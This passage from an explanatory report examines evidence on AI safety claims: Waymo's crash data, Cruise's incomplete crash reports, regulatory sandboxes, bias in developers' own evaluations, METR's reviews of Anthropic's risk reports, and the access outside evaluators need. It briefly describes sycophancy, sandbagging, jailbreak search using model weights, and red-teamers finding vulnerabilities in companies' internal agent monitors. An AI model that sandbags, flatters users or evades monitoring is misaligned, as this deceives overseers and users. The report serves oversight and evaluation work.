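Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did a separate analysis for IIHS, published as the institute report *Rise of the machines*. Companies have to report scrapes that most drivers would never report to the police, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. About 22% qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be roughly 60–76%.

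Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report takes judgement, but a few disputed cases would not change the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have had to miss more than two-thirds of the real total for the two rates to be equal. They used their own method and benchmark but relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

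The two analyses agree much less about individual cities:

| City | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | Injury crashes, to June 2026 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

Waymo had only just started in Austin when the IIHS data ended, so that difference may well be due to chance. The San Francisco difference is harder to explain. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most, and the benchmark's injury rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. These are reasons for caution about using either the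 IIHS figure or Waymo's as a single number for San Francisco.

#### What critics say

In *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (2026), Hawkins reports several objections from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group that found that 45% of Waymo's reported crashes involved no passengers. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so its injury rate could be lower even if it drove no better. Waymo concedes that this explains part of the benefit, but replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, which answers most of the objection.

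The group also says that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers. A type of crash can become a larger share of the total while becoming less common. If people have 30 rear-end crashes and 70 others over some distance, and driverless cars have 18 and 5 over the same distance, the rear-end share rises from 30% to 78% even though there are 40% fewer of these crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, and acknowledges that this method can't show whether any type has become more or less common.

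It matters little for the comparison that Waymo's total mileage is tiny next to the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year, though critics also complain about this. The comparison's precision depends on how many crashes one would expect over Waymo's mileage, much as an opinion poll's precision depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

Streetsblog USA makes the stronger objection that "safer than humans" is too low a standard, because the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says that it uses this average to measure the effect on present-day driving, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018–2021. Injury claims for Waymo were 90% lower than for those cars,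 and 92% lower than for all human-driven cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, but comparing Waymo only with careful drivers might reduce it more.

The results also apply only to the kinds of driving Waymo did. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Crash records leave out some harms. Hawkins mentions Waymo cars passing school buses during pick-ups and one blocking an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting.

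This evidence supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do, and crash reporting made the evidence possible. It doesn't show what the staged permits contributed, because nobody has compared similar companies with and without them. California's stages also can't explain the low crash rate in Phoenix, which is in Arizona.

### What Cruise left out

An accident involving Cruise, a driverless car company that General Motors owned, shows why regulators need a way to check the reports that companies must file. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

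Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. The DMV said that Cruise initially showed its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned of the rest from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video but had internet trouble, and that they had not pointed out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

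In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

If reporting had been voluntary, Cruise could have said nothing about the crash. But the duty to report didn't by itself produce an honest account. The omission came to light because there was a recording, more than one agency was asking questions, and the agencies talked to each other. Cruise was penalised because the law made an incomplete report an offence. A developer's voluntary account of a limited AI release usually has none of these checks.

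### Regulatory sandboxes

California's permits address whether a product should be on the road, while regulatory sandboxes usually have a broader purpose that includes helping companies bring new products to market. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016. Selected firms could try a financial product on a limited number of real customers, under supervision and with agreed protections. The FCA could adapt some of its rules for the test or explain how they applied.

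Articles 57 to 61 of the EU AI Act set rules for similar schemes and for tests outside them:

- **Entry.** Under Articles 57 and 58, each member state must have at least one sandbox or take part in a joint one. A company applies, and agrees a plan with the authority for a limited period of development and testing. Small companies generally take part free of charge.
- **Supervision.** The authority advises the company, and can suspend the tests if it finds a significant risk that the company can't reduce. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act, but remains liable for harm to others.
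- **Exit report.** The authority describes what the company did, the results and what they learned. The company can use this report to help show that its product complies with the Act. The public sees it only if both the company and the authority agree.
- **Personal data.** Article 59 allows some reuse of personal data to develop systems in the public interest, under strict conditions.
- **Real-world testing.** Article 60 allows companies to test certain high-risk systems outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months with one possible extension. They need an approved plan, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires participants' informed consent, which they can withdraw. There is an exception for some law-enforcement tests.

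It is too early to judge the Act's sandboxes by their results. The Act originally gave member states until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running, but the May 2026 political agreement to amend it moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The National Law Review reported in July that the amendments had taken effect, and that the main duties for high-risk systems would now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

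Exit reports are published only if the company agrees, which may limit what outsiders learn from them. If 20 companies completed a sandbox and only the ten with good results agreed to publish, the public would see ten successes and none of the ten failures.

### The AI Airlock and the Singapore pilot

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI. In December 2024 it announced five products for the pilot. One predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to become seriously ill, and another drafts summaries of radiology reports. The others answer clinicians' questions from medical guidelines, help plan cancer care, and monitor how well other AI products perform in hospitals.

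The pilot mainly looked at how a regulator should test and monitor such products, including how to detect invented statements in a model's answers, explain a prediction to a clinician, and notice when a product gets worse after approval. This is useful for a regulator to learn, but taking part didn't amount to approval, and the pilot did not measure whether patients fared better with the regulator's involvement than without it. Five products are also very few to generalise from. Even if all five had been free of serious faults, up to 45% of similar products could still have one.

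Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot involved more products and gave outside testers the main role. The AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, launched it in February 2025. They paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies, and published a report with case studies that May. The testers examined complete applications, such as chatbots and document summarisers, instead of the underlying models alone.

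The main lessons were about how to test. Each pair had to work out which failures mattered in its own setting, because general benchmarks rarely matched the application. Suitable test data seldom existed, so testers often had to create it. They learned more by examining the steps inside an application than by checking only its final answer. They also found that people need to carefully check a language model used as a grader.

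The Singapore pilot is good evidence that outside testers can work on commercial AI products without years of preparation. It can't show how much safer the 17 applications became, because each pair of tester and developer chose its own risks and measures. To learn that, the organisers could have had the testers run the same tests before and after the developers fixed the applications, and then counted failures once the applications were in use.

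### Safety, or speed to market?

Most of the numbers on regulatory sandboxes are about business. In its review of the first year, the FCA reported accepting 50 of 146 applicants and said 41 firms had tested their products. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group continued towards a wider launch, and at least 40% received investment during or after the test. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later estimated that entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its chance of raising any by about 50%.

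These results suggest that the sandbox helped firms, although the FCA also chose promising ones. They reveal little about whether customers were harmed less. A high launch rate could mean that supervision made the products safe, that they were already safe, or that the test was too small to reveal their faults. Investors may also treat a place in the sandbox as a sign of official approval, which would help firms raise money regardless of what the tests showed.

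A sandbox can still make products safer, for example when a supervisor spots a fault and the company fixes it before launch. To show that it does, a regulator would have to record the faults it found, then compare complaints or injuries from products in the sandbox with those from similar products outside it. If there are more suitable applicants than places, the regulator could choose among them by lottery, which would make the comparison much more convincing.

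### What general-purpose models lack

The evidence on driverless cars is better largely because of four conditions that general-purpose models seldom meet:

| | Driverless taxis | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Countable harm | A crash happens at a known time and place, and usually leaves damage | Fraud or dangerous advice may cause harm months later, with no visible link to the model |
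| Known exposure | Miles driven | Requests, which vary from a recipe to a hacking task and which developers rarely publish by type |
| Human benchmark | Police and mileage records for the same cities | Usually none |
| Compulsory reports | Every serious crash, with penalties for omissions | Limited duties on the largest developers, some of them very new |

Laws could fix the last of these fairly quickly, and some governments have begun to require reports and audits from the largest developers. Governments could also require companies to publish the number of requests in each category of use. A benchmark would be harder to create, because nobody knows how often a person giving informal advice on medicines makes a dangerous mistake, or how many cyberattacks would have happened without a model's help.

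Narrow uses are more promising. A hospital that uses a model to draft radiology summaries can count the drafts, have specialists check a random sample for serious errors, and compare the error rate with that of summaries doctors write unaided. If those errors also had to be reported, a trial would come close to the conditions of driverless car trials. But the hospital's results would give almost no information about how safely the same model does other work, such as writing computer code for millions of people.

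## Are developers' evaluations of their own products reliable?

Driverless taxi companies have to report their crashes, but most published evidence about the safeguards on general-purpose models comes voluntarily from the companies that sell them. The developer decides which tests to run, how hard to push the model, when to stop and what to publish. Any of these decisions can make the evidence misleading, even if every published number is accurate.

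### How accurate results can mislead

The choice of tests matters most when none of them checks for a fault the model has. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI required no test for sycophancy, so the model could pass every required safety test and still flatter people into bad decisions. OpenAI probably overlooked the need for such a test, but leaving it out deliberately would have produced the same passing results.

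*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. If testers make little effort, the model looks less dangerous and seems to need fewer safeguards. In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests on which leading models did badly. Google's security researchers then repeated some of the tests in *Project Naptime* (2024), giving the models a debugger, other tools and several attempts. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tasks and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another. Meta's basic setup was enough to keep the scores low, even though Meta had tested other companies' models as well as its own and had no obvious reason to want low scores.

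A developer can also change the standard its product must meet. Anthropic's safety policy requires stricter protection for more capable models. In May 2025, the company amended one level of protection so that its security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4 under the amended standard. Anthropic published the change and may have had good reasons for it, but meeting the amended standard was weaker evidence of security than meeting the original would have been.

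Stopping a test once the result looks good is harder to document, because outsiders seldom know when a developer had planned to stop. This resembles expanding a release after the first clean batch. If a developer tests a useless safeguard at the usual 5% significance level, checks the data up to five times and stops at the first good result, the safeguard has about a 14% chance of seeming to work. With up to ten checks, the chance rises to about 19%. No published case clearly shows an AI developer doing this with a safety test. Anthropic, by contrast, ran its public demonstration for the full week and reported the late successes.

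### The versions nobody saw

The best-documented AI example of leaving results out involves Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking. It shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which they prefer, and ranks models by the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

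If all 27 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually remove this error, but large developers also had an advantage in data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

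The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said any developer could test privately. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes in the same ranking, so they had both a reason to look for unfairness and a good view of how the system worked.

Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, and this version ranked second. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", but anyone who assumed that its ranking applied to the downloadable version was misled.

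None of this measures safety, but the same selection would work on a safety test and would be harder to notice there. If a developer tries 27 versions of a filter against one set of attacks and reports the best, readers need to know about the other 26 or see how that version scores on attacks that weren't used to choose it.

### What happened in medicine

In medicine, the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined evidence from 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. In the following table, a risk ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in studies that the manufacturer had sponsored.

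| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.19–1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The evidence on harms was too uncertain to show a difference. The last row suggests that sponsored researchers were also more likely to draw conclusions their own results didn't support.

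The usual quality checks did not explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in how studies assigned patients at random, concealed the assignment, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), with a ratio of 1.25, so a reader who checked only these points would have had no reason to trust the sponsored studies less.

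Drug trials suggest how a developer's evaluation can favour its own product. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly. In 90% of the sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. These results can't all be right about which drug is best, but a company can get a favourable result from a well-run trial through its choice of dose, patients or outcome.

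The comparison with AI is closest for tests of whether a safeguard works, because the developer is in much the same position as a company testing its own drug. It is weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities, which resemble studies of harm, where the review was inconclusive. In both cases, the size of the bias may differ between AI and drugs. Drug companies have to register many trials in advance and submit detailed data to regulators. AI developers face fewer such checks, which could make the bias larger. But an outsider can retest a public model within hours, while repeating a drug trial may take years, so an AI company has more reason to fear that someone will expose an exaggeration.

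An AI developer can also have an incentive to score high on some tests and low on others. A high score on a difficult mathematics test helps to sell a model, while a high score on a test of bomb-making knowledge may require expensive safeguards. A finding that AI speeds up the company's own research may both impress investors and trigger stricter safety measures.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

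Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR has reviewed several parts of them. In one part, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers the February version of that argument.

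METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had surveyed staff about what the model could do. METR criticised the survey's small sample, question wording and limited choice of answers, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

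Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. Suppose 16 people took part. Sixteen negative answers would mean, with 95% confidence, that no more than 17% of similar staff would answer positively. Excluding the blank answer would raise that limit only to 18%, but if the person who left it blank would have answered positively, the limit would be 26%. The mistake was small and easy to correct, but it remained until an outsider checked the data.

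METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating an important field. Anthropic therefore seems to have reached the right conclusion without enough evidence to justify its confidence when it published. METR expected the company to revise the public report in response.

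#### "Less than two"

The August report raised a harder problem. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and other internal data. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the accounts of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research compared as follows:

| Account | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report | Just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, though above 2 was plausible |
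| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |

The developer's public wording, "less than two", was true of every central estimate in the table but still misleading. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

No available method could reliably tell 1.97 from 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, for example, there would be about a 46% chance that the true value was above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat. A public reader had no way to know that the estimate was so close to 2.

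The number matters for safeguards because Anthropic has set a threshold near it. A forum post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, quotes the company's definition of the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely by the time it reaches this threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). Estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same measurement, but Anthropic's plan calls for those measures only at 2.03.

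In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

#### How fast was it by October?

METR published a second document on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The main calculation gave 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the team thought the true figure was about 2, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

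The result depends partly on which models the calculation includes. Anthropic gave a figure of about 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A calculation that uses only released models may miss the most recent progress, even if nobody intends to hide it.

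The answer also depends on which progress is counted towards the threshold. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed. If overall progress was 1.9 times as fast, AI's contribution alone would have made it about 1.72 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). A company that counted only this contribution could report that it was comfortably below the threshold, while another that counted all progress would be almost at it. The baseline matters too. Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, so the speed-up would be larger if it were measured against a time before such help.

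80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic later stated, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it had crossed the threshold. It based this on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. The filing shows that the company was close enough in August for the difference between "roughly" and "less than" to matter. The August statement may still have been correct, because the models had improved since then.

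#### Not every review found a problem

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to a heading in the newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questions the method but affirms that the risk is low.

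METR's reviews give little reason to think that Anthropic's main conclusions about catastrophic risk were wrong. METR mostly criticized Anthropic for publishing weaker evidence, or using more reassuring wording, than the underlying facts justified. That is a serious fault in a safety report, because outsiders need the evidence most when they can't check the conclusion any other way.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

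If AI developers resembled the sponsors of the antipsychotic trials, each would find its own models safest. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published some evidence on this in two reports with nearly the same title, *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. Each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both gave access through an API and relaxed some external safeguards so that filters would not hide how the models themselves behaved.

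Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mainly in simulated situations designed to elicit misbehavior. It found o3 at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which too readily helped simulated users with harmful projects. Every model tested from either company except o3 showed some sycophancy.

OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions, without web search, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models refused less often but made more false statements. Which models did better on that test depends on how many unanswered questions one would accept to avoid a wrong answer.

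Both companies published results that favoured their competitor, which is encouraging. But each knew that the other was about to publish, so an unfair report would have been risky. The tests may also have suited one company's models better than the other's. A developer that designs a test on its own models may already have trained away the failures the test reveals, which would make those models look better. It also knows how to get good performance from them.

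The exchange can't show how much either company overstates its own safety. Measuring that would require both companies to run the same test on the same model and compare the results. The companies also removed some safeguards, which made the models' behaviour easier to see but left the finished products largely untested. In a useful repeat, the companies would keep those safeguards in place and agree on the scoring before either saw any results.

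### Do developers and outsiders report the same things?

Developers and outsiders often test different things, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined how 186 developer reports issued at a model's release and 183 post-release evaluations covered subjects such as bias, privacy, labour and environmental costs. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas had declined over time. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, but only developers could say authoritatively where their data came from or how they had trained a model. The study is good evidence of what developers leave out, but it doesn't estimate how accurate the published results were.

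Some developers' claims can be compared directly with outside measurements. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the test, measured about 10% for the version released the following April, which was not the model OpenAI had first tested. OpenAI may also have used more computing power and better supporting software, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. Both figures may well have been accurate, but only Epoch's was for the model customers could use.

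Researchers retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, and most of the original claims did not hold up. However, the researchers included academic defences and chose defences whose claims looked strong. Waymo's evaluation of itself held up much better against a separate analysis by IIHS, perhaps partly because Waymo publishes most of the underlying data.

### What a reader needs in order to check a result

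McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profits. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under STREAM, a developer should report on six aspects of a test:

- Relevance to the threat: what harm the test concerns, and what a high or low score would mean for it.
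- Construction and grading: how many questions there were, what a typical one looked like, who wrote them, and how reliable the grading was.
- Elicitation: which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards and tools, and how hard it tried to get the best performance.
- Performance: the scores, with their uncertainty and the number of runs.
- Baseline: how well people or other systems did on the same test, and under what conditions.
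- Interpretation: how the results led to the developer's conclusion, and what result would have changed it.

OpenAI did not give a starting rate for its claim about its safety summaries, and Anthropic did not say how many trials its claim about blocking Amazon's technique was based on.

STREAM was designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, so a report on a safeguard should add a comparison condition, details of any attackers and the false-alarm rate. The developer should also list the versions it tried and the tests it planned but didn't publish. Even a complete report only lets readers judge the test as the developer describes it. To check that description, they would need data, access to the model or an independent repetition of the test.

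Many developers disclose much less detail than this. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies on how much they disclose about data, computing, testing and use. The average score was about 40 out of 100 at the end of 2025, compared with 58 the year before. Part of the fall probably came from a revised, more demanding list of questions, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Scores varied widely between companies, with IBM at 95 and xAI at 14.

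Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI no credit for stating in the o3 and o4-mini system card that its data processing included "rigorous filtering", which the raters considered too vague. Their example of a sufficient answer lists six steps, from stripping out formatting code to removing test questions from the training data. OpenAI received one of the first 29 points, for naming the program that collects its web pages and explaining how website owners can block it. Those points concern data and computing, so the low score doesn't mean that OpenAI reported its safety tests equally badly. But "extensive red-teaming" has the same weakness as "rigorous filtering", because no result could contradict it.

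### Why a developer may still be the better tester

A developer can examine versions of a model that nobody else has, search its records of real use, and repeat a test after each change to a safeguard. Replaying OpenAI's recent private conversations predicted misbehaviour more accurately than replaying old public ones. Developers also know best how to get strong performance from their models, which may partly explain the o3 score that Epoch couldn't match. The same skill would be valuable in testing for dangerous capabilities if they were willing to use it.

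Companies also have good reasons to find faults early. Repairing a model before release costs much less than withdrawing it from millions of users, and a false assurance of safety can harm the company's own staff and computers. Some of the most damaging evidence in this field comes from developers themselves. Anthropic, for example, found that its first classifier prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

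According to a personal blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its assessment of two of the four kinds of risk in the report, though neither went above "low". One change followed its disclosure of a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A company that cared only about looking safe would have had little reason to publish this. But during those months, any assurance that relied on the classifiers was weaker than Anthropic knew, so a developer's honesty is not enough to make its evaluations reliable.

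Outsiders make mistakes too, as AISI did in setting up some of its hacking tests. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is also open to dispute. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that Mythos had gained a one-off jump in ability from a much larger training run, and that allowing for this would reduce the speed-up to about 1.4. According to 80,000 Hours, the reply to Ord is that METR didn't base its conclusion mainly on the test scores. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found more informative, so other researchers can't settle the disagreement.

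Outside evaluators also have interests that could bias them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation. OpenAI paid for the development of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to much of it, which Epoch did not make clear at first. Evaluators may also get more attention for reporting a dramatic failure than for reporting that a safeguard works as described.

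### A general bias, or a collection of instances?

In AI, there are known cases of developers' results being too favourable. They involve more than one large developer and several of the ways a result can be skewed, so it would be unreasonable to treat them all as isolated accidents. But nobody has measured how often this happens, or how large the effect is. The known cases are also a poor sample, because researchers tend to retest claims that look suspicious, journalists report disagreements more readily than agreements, and problems in unpublished tests never come to light.

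The medical evidence makes some general bias likely, at least in claims that a safeguard works. But it doesn't show that the ratio of 1.27 applies to AI or that every developer is equally biased. Anthropic appears often in this section partly because it published detailed reports and let METR examine them, which gave its critics more to correct than if it had published nothing.

Researchers could measure the bias by collecting pairs of results from a developer and an outsider who tested the same version of a product for the same thing. Without any bias, the developer's result should be the more favourable in about half of the pairs. If the true share were 65%, a study would need about 85 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would have to choose the pairs before anyone knew the outsiders' results, for example by drawing at random from all the safeguard claims in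 a year's system cards. With fewer pairs, they could still detect a large bias, but they would probably miss one the size found in medicine.

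## What does an outside evaluator need?

To check a developer's claim about a safeguard, an outside evaluator must be able to test the version the claim describes and be free to publish the result. Anyone can test a product already on sale. The evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test anything else, including the unprotected model used for comparison.

### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. An evaluator with *black-box* access sends requests to a model and sees only its answers. *White-box* access adds the model's weights and internal calculations, which the evaluator can inspect or change. *Outside-the-box* access means information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as training data, code and the results of internal tests. Developers usually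 grant something in between, and each addition lets an outsider check further claims:

| What the evaluator can use | Claims the evaluator can check |
|---|---|
| The public product | Attackers can't easily get harmful answers, and ordinary users rarely meet a wrongful refusal |
| A version without safeguards | A safeguard reduces harm by the stated amount |
| The model's written reasoning | The model did not cheat on a test or hold back |
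| Weights and internal calculations | Safety training survives further training |
| Training data and records | Training did not reward the bad behaviour, and the model had not seen the test questions |
| Monitoring records | Misbehaviour in real use is as rare as the developer reports |
| Staff and internal messages | The developer has reported all the relevant tests and incidents |

Access to the public product is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, because one working jailbreak proves it, but it is much less useful for showing that a safeguard holds. An attacker who sees only the model's answers has to find jailbreaks by trial and error, while one with the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would shift the probability of a forbidden answer, which makes the search far more efficient. An evaluator with the weights can also train the model further to see whether it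 still has dangerous abilities that it normally refuses to use. If these methods fail too, the evidence for the safeguard is stronger. But few real attackers have the weights of a hosted model, so an attack that requires them doesn't show that the public product is unsafe.

By late 2025, OpenAI was granting several of these levels of access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how testers of biological and cyber risks received models with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the chain of thought directly to look for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

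Some tests require equipment or expertise that few outside evaluators have. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, it trained copies for harmful tasks to estimate the worst that users could do with it. Few outsiders could repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results instead, and changed the procedure on their advice. Such a review can expose a badly designed test, but the reviewers still rely on the developer to have run it as described.

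Outsiders can't test a company's internal safeguards through its public product. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found new vulnerabilities. In March 2026, a METR employee had found several in Anthropic's internal monitoring in the same way.

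Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had two days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack and later returned for four more. Three people each reading one record every 30 seconds would need about six eight-hour days just to read Hugging Face's roughly 17,600 records of the agents' actions. The researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

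### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". The details took longer to settle, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

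Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms at length, which makes Apollo's agreement the easiest of the four to compare with Anthropic's:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six people | Six people for four months |
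| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves contacts in advance, and Apollo can ask for others |
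| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Disputed redactions | METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes how Anthropic's staff should treat METR and reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in large banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can't choose its regulator or negotiate what the inspectors may see.

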